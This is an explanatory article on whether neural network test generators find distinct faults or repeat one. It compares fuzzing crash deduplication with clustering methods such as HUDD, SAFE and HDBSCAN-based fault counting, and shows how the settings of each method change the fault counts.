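# Do neural network test generators find many different faults or the same fault many times?

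## Why is counting failing inputs not enough?

Neural network testing is the search for inputs that make a trained network behave wrongly. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, called neurons, and adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly one neuron's value affects the next. Programmers write the code that arranges the layers, but the rules that turn an input into an output come from training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Most research on testing these programs deals with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and lane-keeping systems, which turn a camera image into a steering angle.

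A failing input is an input on which the network's output is wrong according to the test's rule for correct behaviour. If a classifier labels a handwritten 5 as a 6, the picture is a failing input and the wrong label is a misprediction. For a lane-keeping system, the failing input may be a road on which the simulated car leaves its lane. Test generators are programs that create new inputs to make a network fail, and some produce thousands of failures. The number of failures is usually larger than the number of things wrong with the network, because a single weakness can make many inputs fail.

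### How a generator makes a network fail

Generators differ mainly in what they change. Many start from a seed, an existing input with a known correct label, and alter its pixels. DeepXplore, for instance, brightens the image or covers part of it with random pixels. Others alter an input model, a compact description that a program turns into the actual input. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes a road by the control points of a smooth curve along its centre line, shifts those points slightly, rejects any road that crosses itself, and uses a simulator to drive the car along the result. The rest work in the latent space of a generative model, a separate network that has learned to encode each image as a much shorter list of numbers and to decode such lists into plausible images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang,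 2026) encodes a seed, such as an 8, and an image from another class, such as a 9. It moves a set distance from the 8 towards the 9, replaces the new point with the nearest code the generative model has learned, and decodes that code into a picture that should still look like an 8.

Pixel changes are simple, but Riccio and Tonella (2022) warn in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that a generator which makes only small changes may never move far from its seeds. Input models give realistic inputs only where someone can write a good model, and Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) judge in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that this confines them to simple or well-structured domains. Latent-space methods are limited by the quality of the generative model.

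A generator also needs a rule for deciding that the network is wrong, because a wrong answer does not make the network crash. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car still returns the name of an animal. The usual rule is that a small change to a seed should not change the label. Duan and colleagues apply this rule and also a different one, which counts a failure whenever two networks disagree about the same input. They note that a changed prediction is a sign of instability, not proof of an error. Riccio and Tonella checked the output of five generators with two automated validators and 220 human assessors. The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, but the seed's label was no longer correct for some valid inputs. So even without duplicates, a raw failure count can include inputs on which the network was right.

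### One fault, many failures

Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, define a service failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. A fault is the common cause behind a group of failures, and in ordinary software a programmer can often locate it. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, give a toy program that takes two whole numbers, X and Y. When both are greater than 0 and less than 10, the program should output twice X, but a wrong statement outputs X instead. The program fails on all 81 such pairs, and correcting that statement fixes every failure.

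On a chart of X and Y, those failures fill a solid square. A different mistake, testing for Y ≤ 0 instead of Y ≤ 1, makes the program fail along a straight line. If the mistake is a wrong operation that runs only when X and Y are both divisible by 4, the failures are isolated points spread over the whole chart, even though one statement causes them all.

Failing inputs seem to form solid regions more often than scattered points. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a progress report to NASA, presents work with Paul Ammann on programs that students had written to a single specification for processing radar tracks. They varied two inputs over a fine grid, held the others fixed, and marked where a program went wrong. The "failure regions" they scanned, meaning the parts of the input space that cause failure, had no correct points in their interior. One region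 showed up on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, while another needed a spacing of 0.000001. Chen and colleagues list several other studies that found failing inputs in contiguous regions. Adaptive random testing relies on this regularity. It picks each new test far from the tests that have already passed, because a close neighbour would probably behave the same way. In some experiments it needed half as many tests as plain random testing to reach the first failure.

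### What a count rewards

Counting failing inputs can favour a generator that mostly repeats one failure. Suppose generators A and B each create 1,000 inputs for the same digit classifier. A returns 500 failing inputs, but 490 are near-copies of a thin 5 that the classifier labels as a 6, with the lower loop slightly more closed each time. The other ten look different. B returns 40 failing inputs of 12 kinds, including slanted 7s labelled as 1s and closed-topped 4s labelled as 9s.

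A has more failures than B, 500 to 40, and a higher failure rate, with 50% of its created inputs failing against B's 4%. Yet A has found at most 11 kinds of failure, the thin 5 and up to ten others, while B has found 12. Somebody who inspected 20 of A's failures, picked at random, would find 19.6 thin 5s on average. A's large count suggests that this weakness is easy to reach from the seeds. It does not show how often real users would meet the weakness, because a generator searches for failures rather than sampling ordinary use.

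Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) write in *CAFD* that the number of mispredictions is a common measure in neural network testing, but that comparing methods by failure rate is "highly misleading" about how many faults each one detects.

Software security had the same problem with fuzzing, a technique in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps the ones that crash it. An experiment in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured how much crash counts can differ from bug counts. The researchers had 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source code, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change had fixed. Nine bugs caused the vast majority of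 the crashes. Three of them accounted for about 98% of the inputs, while another accounted for only two inputs.

The standard shortcuts for removing duplicates did badly on this test. The fuzzer AFL treats a crash as unique if its path through the code contains a step that no earlier crash took, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes shared. This rule counted 57,044 "unique" crashes. Stack hashing, which compares the last few functions in progress when the program crashed, counted 595. It also merged different bugs. About 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug, so a tester who relied on them would have missed real bugs.

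Counting failing inputs can exaggerate the difference between tools. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, produced significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in bugs found was small and fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

Fuzzing researchers now treat removing duplicates as a separate problem. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its deduplication method on more than 300,000 crashing inputs that come from just 50 known bugs in 14 programs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for bugs, gives no credit for a crash whose signature matches an earlier one, though a model can still earn credit twice by reaching one defect through two routes in the code. The repair system in *PatchIsland* (2026) reruns each new crash against its existing patches and marks the crash as a duplicate if a patch stops it.

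### Why a network's faults are harder to find

In ordinary software, two crashes belong to one bug if one small fix removes both. This test doesn't work for a neural network, which has no faulty statement to correct. Its errors come from thousands or millions of weights acting together, and the code around them may be sound. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that misbehaves because somebody misconfigured its training or supplied unrepresentative examples. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2021) calls the notion of a fault in networks "elusive" and holds that retraining, not debugging, is the only remedy.

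Their claim about the remedy is a little too strong. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods. Six retrain the whole network, assuming that the fault is in the training data or process. Two alter particular layers, and eight try to find the neurons responsible for the errors and adjust their weights. The retraining methods corrected the most errors overall, but the others corrected some too. The study does show that specialists disagree about where in a network a fault lies. Repairs can also break things that worked, so an input that fails before retraining and passes afterwards is weaker evidence of a fault than a crash that a two-line patch removes.

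A faulty network can also have more than one correct repair. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested tools that try to identify the mistake behind a badly trained network, such as a wrong learning rate or a missing layer. When only the one known repair for each network counted as correct, the best conventional tool found on average 31% of the faults it should have found. They then searched for alternative repairs that worked at least as well as the known one, and when these also counted as correct, the best score rose to 61%.

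Researchers have no agreed place to look for a fault in a neural network, and they have used the word "fault" in incompatible ways. The repair methods that You and colleagues studied treat each wrong prediction as a fault, so 500 mispredictions are 500 faults. According to *TopoMap* (2025), Humbatova and colleagues define a fault as a shortcoming caused by a human mistake in development or training. By that definition, one bad training setting could cause all 500 mispredictions, and a network that mispredicts without any human mistake would have no faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues mean a distinct cause of mispredictions, which may be a gap in what the network learned about one sort of input. Only their usage fits the question of whether a generator finds different problems or the same one repeatedly. Researchers can't identify such faults by inspecting the network, so they have to estimate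 them, typically by using an algorithm to cluster similar failures and counting the clusters.

### Alike in which space?

That estimate relies on a pattern from ordinary software, where inputs that are close together tend to fail for the same reason. But closeness depends on what you measure. In the toy program with the wrong operation, the failures scatter everywhere when plotted by X and Y, but they all land on the same point when plotted by the remainders of X and Y after division by 4.

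The most literal choice is the input space, the set of all possible inputs. For MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, each input is 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. Distance in this space is easy to compute but often misleading. Moving a 5 two pixels to the left changes many pixel values, though a person sees the same 5. Riccio and Tonella also point out that only a tiny part of the input space consists of recognisable images, and the rest is meaningless.

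A feature space has properties of the input as its axes. Some researchers choose the properties by hand. Zohdinasab and colleagues asked people to describe how digits and roads varied, then turned the answers into formulas for properties such as the boldness of a digit or the number of turns in a road. The shifted 5 is exactly as bold as the original, so the two now count as alike. But a 3 and an 8 with equal boldness and slant also count as alike unless another axis separates them. Other researchers take the features from a separate network that has already learned to recognise images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each picture by 512 internal values of VGG-16, a network trained on millions of labelled photographs. These features capture more than a handful of formulas can, but each one is much harder to name.

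Each axis of an activation space is the value of one neuron in the network under test. Two pictures are close together in this space if the network processes them in a similar way, however they look to a person. Two nearly identical 5s, one labelled as a 6 and the other as a 3, may be close in pixels and in boldness but far apart in the network's last layers, which produce the two wrong labels. HUDD, one of the retraining methods in the comparison by You and colleagues, groups failures by heatmaps of the network's internal values, so the tester needs access to those values. Retraining changes them, so the groups describe only one version of the network. VGG-16 does not change, so a tester can use its features to compare the failures of the old version with those of the new one.

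## How are failing inputs grouped into fault types?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed a clustering procedure that several later studies have reused. It represents each misprediction as a vector, finds dense clusters of vectors, and counts each cluster as one fault. HUDD, an older method based on heatmaps, uses the network's internal values, while SAFE uses only the images. Lionel Briand of the University of Ottawa co-authored all three, so their agreement on how to count faults partly reflects the views of one research group.

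### Turning a misprediction into numbers

Aghababaeyan and colleagues first run the network on its test and training images and collect every image it misclassifies. The training images can add many errors. LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, misclassified 1,215 of MNIST's 10,000 test images and 8,055 of its 60,000 training images.

If the network outputs a number instead of a label, researchers have to choose how large an error counts as a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, counted a steering angle as wrong when it missed the true angle by more than a threshold, and averaged their counts over thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. A stricter threshold counts more inputs as failures, so this choice can change the number of clusters later found.

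Aghababaeyan and colleagues next extract 512 features from each failing picture using the VGG-16 network. These features are the activation values just after the network's last convolutional layer. (Convolutional layers slide small pattern detectors across an image.) They then rescale each feature so that its smallest value in the set becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Otherwise, a feature with a wide range would dominate the distances.

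They add two more columns, the true class and the class that the network predicted, because they expect clusters to match causes better if the rows also record how the network went wrong. Two nearly identical 5s with different wrong labels now also differ in the predicted-class column. If that column runs from 0 to 1 like the others, it is only one of 514 similar columns, but if it holds raw class numbers from 0 to 9, it could outweigh most of the picture. The difference between two class numbers is also a poor measure of similarity, since an 8 is no more like a 9 than like a 3.

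### Compressing the rows with UMAP

Clustering algorithms do badly with 514 columns because points in a space with that many dimensions are spread so thinly that it is hard to find dense regions with clear gaps between them. The procedure therefore uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to give each row a position in a space with far fewer dimensions. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring rows close together.

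As Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, UMAP draws a sphere around every point in the original space, links points whose spheres overlap, and weights each link by how probable the connection is. Spheres that were too small would break the data into isolated fragments, and spheres that were too large would link every point to every other. UMAP therefore sets each point's radius using the distance to its nth nearest neighbour, where the tester chooses n. It then places the points in a space with fewer dimensions and moves them until their links resemble the original ones as closely as possible.

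UMAP does not preserve density, because the radius adapts to the local spacing. A tight group of near-identical 5s and a loose group of slanted 7s can look equally dense in its output. This is a drawback because the next step looks for dense regions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions along which the data vary most. It preserves density better than UMAP, but each new axis is a weighted sum of the old ones, so PCA handles curved relationships between features poorly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose UMAP for that reason. They rejected a third technique, t-SNE, because it is slower and hard to tune.

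### Finding the clumps

DBSCAN is a density-based clustering algorithm. The tester sets a distance, ε, and a minimum number of points, MinPts. A point with at least MinPts points within ε of it is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within ε of them. The remaining points are noise. The clusters can have any shape, and the tester does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, unlike with k-means.

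DBSCAN's weakness is that it uses one ε for all the data. Suppose the near-identical 5s lie 0.1 apart and the slanted 7s lie 1 apart. With ε at 0.2, DBSCAN finds the 5s but discards the 7s as noise. With ε at 1.5, it finds the 7s but may merge the 5s with another nearby group.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues' procedure uses HDBSCAN, which works through a range of values for the distance threshold ε instead of using a single one. As ε shrinks, large clusters split into smaller ones, and HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that last longest before splitting. The tester sets the minimum cluster size.

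Like DBSCAN, HDBSCAN leaves some points as noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues delete these points because, under their definition, a point outside every cluster belongs to no fault. They take the number of clusters as the minimum number of faults. This is only safe if no two clusters share a cause, since splitting one cause into two clusters makes the count too high. Deleting noise can also make the count too low, because a noise point may be the only known example of a rare fault.

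### Choosing the settings

UMAP and HDBSCAN both have settings to choose, and there is no known correct grouping to check the results against. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several combinations, kept the one that did best on two scores, and then inspected the clusters by eye.

The first score is the Silhouette. For a single point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

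(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near 0 means the point is between two clusters, and a negative score usually means it is in the wrong cluster. The score of a clustering is the average of the scores of all its points.

The Silhouette underrates long, thin clusters. Suppose two parallel rows each have eleven points, with 1 unit between neighbours in a row and 2 units between the rows. DBSCAN with ε at 1.5 and MinPts at 2 separates them perfectly. For a point at the end of a row, the mean distance to the other points in its row (*a*) is 5.5, and the mean distance to the points in the other row (*b*) is about 5.6. Its Silhouette is only 0.02 because most of its own row is far away and the other row is close by.

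The second score, DBCV (density-based clustering validation), suits such shapes better. It compares how densely points connect within each cluster with how densely they connect between clusters. It also runs from −1 to 1.

Both scores reward clusters that are compact and well separated in the chosen space, but those clusters may not match the right causes. The scores can also change a lot depending on the tools used. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose a pipeline for two kinds of data other than images: Android apps, which a classifier sorts into malware and harmless software, and film reviews, which a classifier sorts into positive and negative.

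On the apps, UMAP followed by DBSCAN had a Silhouette score of 0.83. The score was 0.56 with HDBSCAN in place of DBSCAN and 0.06 with PCA in place of UMAP. On the reviews, HDBSCAN did almost as well as DBSCAN (0.87 against 0.91), and the language model that supplied the features mattered much more. RoBERTa's features scored 0.91, ELECTRA's 0.43 and BERT's 0.16, although all three are similar pretrained models.

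UMAP's large lead over PCA calls for some caution because UMAP pulls neighbours together, which could raise the Silhouette score even where the original data had no clear gaps. Attaoui and colleagues checked for something like this on one network, which classifies head positions, and found similar average Silhouette scores with the original features and with UMAP's two-dimensional version. This suggests that the compression does not always inflate the score, though one network is weak evidence for a general rule.

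### What the counts look like

Aghababaeyan and colleagues applied the full procedure to six networks. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of things such as cats and trucks, and SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View.

| Images | Network | Training errors | Test errors | Test errors left as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
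| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

The 85 MNIST clusters were formed from 9,270 training and test errors together, or about 109 errors per cluster. Of these, 87% were training errors and only 1,215 were test errors. Some clusters may contain no test errors, so dividing 1,215 by 85 does not show that each fault causes about 14 test failures. SVHN had 151 training errors and 3,009 test errors, or about 21 errors per cluster.

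More errors do not reliably form more clusters. LeNet-1 made 11,296 errors on MNIST, which formed 137 clusters, while the 12-layer network made 2,880 on CIFAR-10, which formed 187. There may be more ways to misclassify colour photographs of animals and vehicles than grey digits.

With the clusters in place, a set of tests detects a fault if at least one of its inputs belongs to that fault's cluster. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues still used this rule in 2026, with the original code and settings. *DeepGD* (2023), a method for choosing which test images are worth labelling, turns the rule into a fault detection rate:

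faults detected / min(number of inputs chosen, number of faults in the whole dataset).

Suppose a dataset has four faults. A set of ten chosen inputs that includes an example of every fault scores 4/4, or 100%. A set of three chosen inputs that reveals only one fault scores 1/3, or 33%, because three inputs could have revealed at most three faults.

*TEASMA* (2023), which estimates whether a test set is good enough, also uses the term "fault detection rate" but always divides by the total number of faults, so the same three inputs would score 1/4, or 25%. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), a study of which inputs to test first, uses the same formula as DeepGD but counts each misprediction as a fault. A fault detection rate of 90% can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

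### HUDD: clustering by what drove the answer

Apart from the two label columns, the procedure above ignores how the network reached its wrong answer, which HUDD takes into account. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) built HUDD for car systems that watch the driver, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They reasoned that two errors with the same cause should depend on the same neurons.

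HUDD finds those neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. In an ordinary layer, a contribution is the feeding neuron's activation times the weight of the connection, counting only positive weights. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 6 and 2 from two neurons, they get 0.75 and 0.25. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds.

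This produces a heatmap for every layer, with one relevance score per neuron. The input layer's heatmap shows which pixels mattered. For a network that detects where a driver is looking, those were mostly the pupil and part of the eyelid. HUDD uses the internal layers' heatmaps, which tend to leave out things like the background.

For each layer, HUDD rescales the heatmaps and computes the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images. Most of the networks in the study use the AlexNet design, whose eighth layer has heatmaps with 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries, so computing the distances is slow for thousands of images.

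HUDD then groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives different numbers of clusters. HUDD computes a cohesion score for each possible number, with a lower score meaning tighter clusters, and chooses the number beyond which extra clusters barely lower the score.

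After doing this for every layer, it keeps the layer with the lowest score. To compute the score, it multiplies the average distance between images in each cluster by the cluster's share of all the images, adds up the results, and divides by the number of clusters. The shares already make the sum a weighted average, so dividing again favours layers with more clusters, even if those clusters are no tighter. If the average distance in every cluster is 0.4, a layer with ten clusters scores 0.04 and a layer with twenty scores 0.02.

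HUDD's counts are much lower than those in the table above. It sorted 5,371 errors of the gaze network into 16 clusters, 506 errors of a drowsiness detector into 14, and 2,317 errors of a traffic-sign classifier into 20. The 1,554 errors of a network that locates points on a face formed 71 clusters, but only because Fahmy and colleagues clustered the errors separately for seven parts of the face.

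The counts are low partly because an engineer is supposed to look at a few images from each cluster and work out what they have in common, which would be tedious to do 187 times. With five images per cluster, the engineer sees 80 of the 5,371 gaze errors. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), a later paper on the tool, reports that the median share of errors seen across six networks is 6.87%.

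Hierarchical clustering also has no noise category, so an outlier that HDBSCAN would discard goes into whichever cluster fits it best, even if the fit is poor. Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that some of HUDD's clusters may be spurious, grouping varied images that share no clear cause.

### SAFE: clustering by the pictures alone

HUDD needs a network extended to compute relevance scores, but carmakers and their suppliers often buy networks they cannot modify. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues designed SAFE for such cases in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022). They also doubted HUDD's distances, because only a few neurons in a layer may matter for a particular error, and thousands of tiny differences among the rest can outweigh the differences in those few.

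SAFE extracts 512 features per image with VGG-16, reduces them to 256 with PCA, and clusters them with DBSCAN. Unlike Aghababaeyan and colleagues' procedure, it uses neither the true class nor the predicted one. It chooses ε by sorting the distances from each image to its nearest neighbour and finding where the curve bends sharply upwards, then tries different values of MinPts and keeps the one with the best Silhouette score.

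The head-position network made 1,580 errors on its test images. SAFE set ε to 0.9 and MinPts to 9 and found 20 clusters, compared with HUDD's 17. The similar totals do not show that the two methods grouped the images the same way. SAFE groups images with similar VGG-16 features, whereas HUDD groups images on which the tested network relied on similar neurons. SAFE is therefore unlikely to group errors caused by something that VGG-16's features barely capture.

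Whether two clusters count as one fault or two can depend on what the user wants from them. For example, SAFE separated heads with the left eye hidden from heads with the right eye hidden. Attaoui and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an engineer may want to know whether the training images lack one case or both. Another engineer could reasonably call both cases one fault, a hidden eye, which SAFE has then counted twice.

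A method can combine elements of both approaches. Zhang and colleagues took their features for Android apps from the first hidden layer of DeepDrebin, a malware classifier that was also one of the networks they were testing. For that network, their pipeline was structured like SAFE but used the network's own internal values, as HUDD does.

### Naming a fault by its two labels

Another method needs no clustering and takes much less computation. It defines the fault type of a misprediction as the pair of its true class and its predicted class. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* takes this definition from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. For example, every 7 that the network labels as a 1 has the type 7→1. Ten classes allow 10 × 9 = 90 types.

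*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) uses the pairs to compute a fault type coverage rate, which is the number of types among the selected tests divided by the number among all the candidates. The denominator can be less than 90 because a network may never make some of the possible mistakes.

Class pairs need no settings, two researchers will always get the same count, and anyone can understand what 7→1 means. But the number of possible types depends on the number of classes. A malware classifier with two classes has only two types, missed malware and false alarms, while a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000. A lane-keeping system that outputs a steering angle has none unless somebody first divides the angles into classes.

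Grouping failures by pairs of true and predicted labels also merges separate causes. A network might label one 7 as a 1 because the top bar is faint and another because the whole digit leans over. The clustering results suggest that this could be common. Each of the six networks that Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied had ten classes, which allows 90 pairs, but five of them had more than 90 clusters. SVHN had 147 clusters, so at least two must contain the same pair, and probably many do.

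Class pairs also split single causes. HUDD's gaze network had eight classes for where the eye was looking, all around the edge, and none for straight ahead. It gave various wrong answers for eyes looking straight ahead, such as top centre or top left. HUDD put these images in one cluster with an obvious explanation, the missing class, but class pairs would divide them among several types. Another HUDD cluster also contained eyes that the network wrongly labelled as top centre, but their gaze was close to the border with top right. Class pairs could put some of those images under the same type as the straight-ahead ones.

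Counting class pairs instead of mispredictions can reverse the ranking of test selection methods. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, one experiment selected altered MNIST images for a ResNet-20 network. The paper's own method scored 0.95 for finding mispredictions but 0.39 for covering class pairs. KDE, a rival method that prefers inputs unlike the training data, scored 0.18 for mispredictions and 0.95 for class pairs. The exact figures deserve little weight because a few of the published scores are above 1, which should be the maximum for either measure, but the gap between the two methods is large enough to take seriously.

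### How one setting changes the number of faults

Clustering does not have the fixed list of types that class pairs have, so its count moves with its settings. The minimum cluster size has the most direct effect. Suppose a digit classifier makes 100 errors:

- 40 thin 5s labelled as 6s, of which 28 are upright and 12 slanted
- 30 closed-topped 4s labelled as 9s
- 14 slanted 7s labelled as 1s
- 10 looped 2s labelled as 8s
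- 6 crossed 7s labelled as 2s

Suppose also that HDBSCAN separates the upright 5s from the slanted ones whenever both groups are large enough to count as clusters.

| Minimum cluster size | Clusters | Errors left as noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 |

The network and its errors are the same in every row, but the number of "faults" falls from six to two as the minimum group size rises. Small groups get labeled as noise, starting with the crossed 7s, and the 5s stop splitting once the 12 slanted ones are too few to form their own group. Grouping by class pair gives five faults in every row.

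In the SAFE paper, Attaoui and colleagues report that ten of the gaze network's failing images showed an eye in an unusual position. These images form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or less and are treated as noise if it is higher. Attaoui and colleagues think a value above 10 is unlikely in practice, because SAFE sets MinPts from all the dense regions, including this one. But SAFE set MinPts to 9 for the head-position network, and at that setting a fault with four known examples would be missed unless those images lay close to a larger group.

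This can seriously distort comparisons between test generators by penalising the one whose failures are more varied. In the earlier example, generator A produced hundreds of thin 5s and generator B produced 40 failures of 12 kinds. If B's failures are spread evenly, there are three or four of each kind. When each generator's failures are clustered separately with a minimum cluster size of 5, A is credited with at least one fault and B with none, because all of B's failures are treated as noise.

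Building the clusters beforehand from a large pool of errors, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do with the training set, makes this less likely. The 12 kinds may already have clusters, and B needs only one input in each. New failures must then be assigned to these clusters. SAFE assigns a new image to the cluster of the nearest core point, and HUDD to the cluster that contains the nearest failing image. Under either rule, the nearest cluster may still be far away, so without a limit on the distance, a new kind of failure would go into an existing cluster and add nothing to the count.

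## Does each cluster stand for a separate fault?

Counting clusters as faults only works if failures share a cause within a cluster but not across clusters. Researchers have tested this by planting causes of failure and checking whether the clusters recover them, and by retraining a network on part of one cluster to see which failures disappear. Both tests suggest that failures in the same cluster usually share a cause, but the evidence that different clusters are different faults is much weaker.

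### Planting the causes in advance

Attaoui and colleagues planted causes of failure in the test images of six neural networks for cars. Four of the networks detect where a driver is looking, whether the driver's eyes are closed, which way the head is turned, and whether a child is alone on the back seat. The other two predict the steering angle and the positions of nearby cars. For each cause, the researchers took images that the network handled correctly and altered them to make it fail. They could therefore be fairly sure that the alteration caused the failure.

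All six systems received images with added noise, blur or darkness, and images shrunk onto a black background to imitate a badly configured camera. The head-position network also received faces with a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses drawn on them. The back-seat network received scenes with an object absent from its training data, such as a washing machine. There were 29 planted causes, counting each cause separately for each system. Every cause within a system had the same number of images, which ranged from 20 to 90 across systems. The researchers added an equal-sized group of ordinary failures, because a real set of failures would include some with unknown causes.

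They then ran 99 pipelines on these images. Each pipeline extracted features, optionally compressed them, and clustered the result. The features came from VGG-16 or three similar pretrained networks, from heatmaps, or from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The clustering algorithm was DBSCAN, HDBSCAN or k-means, which divides the points into a set number of compact groups.

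The results have two scores, purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause, so a cluster of eight dark images and two blurred ones has a purity of 80%. A pipeline's purity is the average over all clusters that contain at least one planted image. Coverage is the share of planted causes that have a cluster in which at least 90% of the images show that cause. The example cluster would not cover darkness, because only 80% of its images are dark.

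VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN had an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%. It found every planted cause in five of the systems and four of the five planted causes in the back-seat system. Inception-V3, another pretrained network, covered all 29 causes with UMAP and DBSCAN, at a purity of 90.7%.

These scores are far above chance. The gaze images came in five equal groups, four with planted alterations and one ordinary, so a large cluster formed at random would have a purity of about 20%. Some pipelines did little better. Purity for the gaze images was about 26% when the researchers trained VGG-16 further on each system's own images before using k-means. They attribute this to the network losing general features that would have distinguished a noisy image from a dark one, because the extra training used images without the planted alterations.

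There are also two reasons to discount the high scores somewhat. They come from the best of 99 pipelines, and the researchers picked those pipelines using the same data that produced the scores. The planted causes, such as heavy blur or a black border, should be easy for a pretrained network to detect, whereas a real cause might be a shadow that changes the apparent shape of a nose.

The choice of clustering algorithm made a large difference. With VGG-16 and UMAP, replacing DBSCAN with HDBSCAN cut purity from 94.3% to 74.0% and coverage from 96.7% to 41.2%. For the steering images, no planted cause had its own cluster. This casts some doubt on the fault counts of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, which come from VGG-16, UMAP and HDBSCAN. It doesn't refute them, because their procedure also uses the true and predicted classes, and they tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each dataset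 and network. But the DBSCAN version's good scores are not evidence that their HDBSCAN version is accurate.

### Failures that nobody planted

Attaoui and colleagues also tried the pipelines on ordinary failures, which are harder to score because nobody knows their true causes. For three systems whose test images came from a simulator, they guessed the causes from the simulator's settings. For example, they treated a gaze angle close to the border between two classes as a likely cause of error.

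VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN again did well, with 87% purity and 100% coverage. The coverage figure is not comparable with the earlier 96.7%, because the rule for counting a cause as covered was looser. A cluster now covered whichever suspected cause was most common among its images, even if fewer than 90% of them shared it. An image could also belong to several suspected causes, which makes a pure cluster easier to obtain. The test also included only 865 of the head-position network's 1,580 failures. The rest apparently fitted none of the suspected causes and may be the hardest to group.

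### One cause, many clusters

Splitting one cause across several clusters lowers neither purity nor coverage. Suppose darkness causes 80 failures and a pipeline puts them into ten clusters of eight. Every cluster is 100% pure and darkness is covered, but counting each cluster as a fault would give ten faults for one cause.

Attaoui and colleagues measured how often this happened for the eight pipelines that did best on purity or coverage. The table counts only clusters that captured a planted cause.

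| Features | Compression | Clustering | Purity | Causes covered (of 29) | Clusters | Clusters per covered cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | k-means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 | 1.1 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | k-means | 91.9% | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 | 6.6 |
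| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 5.6 |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 88.8% | 25 | 97 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | none | HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 284 | 11.8 |

All eight pipelines have a purity between 88.8% and 94.9%, yet they produce from 18 to 284 clusters for the same 29 causes. The pipeline with the best overall record, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, produces about six times as many clusters as there are causes. One of the k-means pipelines comes closest, with 24 clusters, but it missed nine causes. Its total is close only because it split some causes into several clusters, which partly offset the ones it missed.

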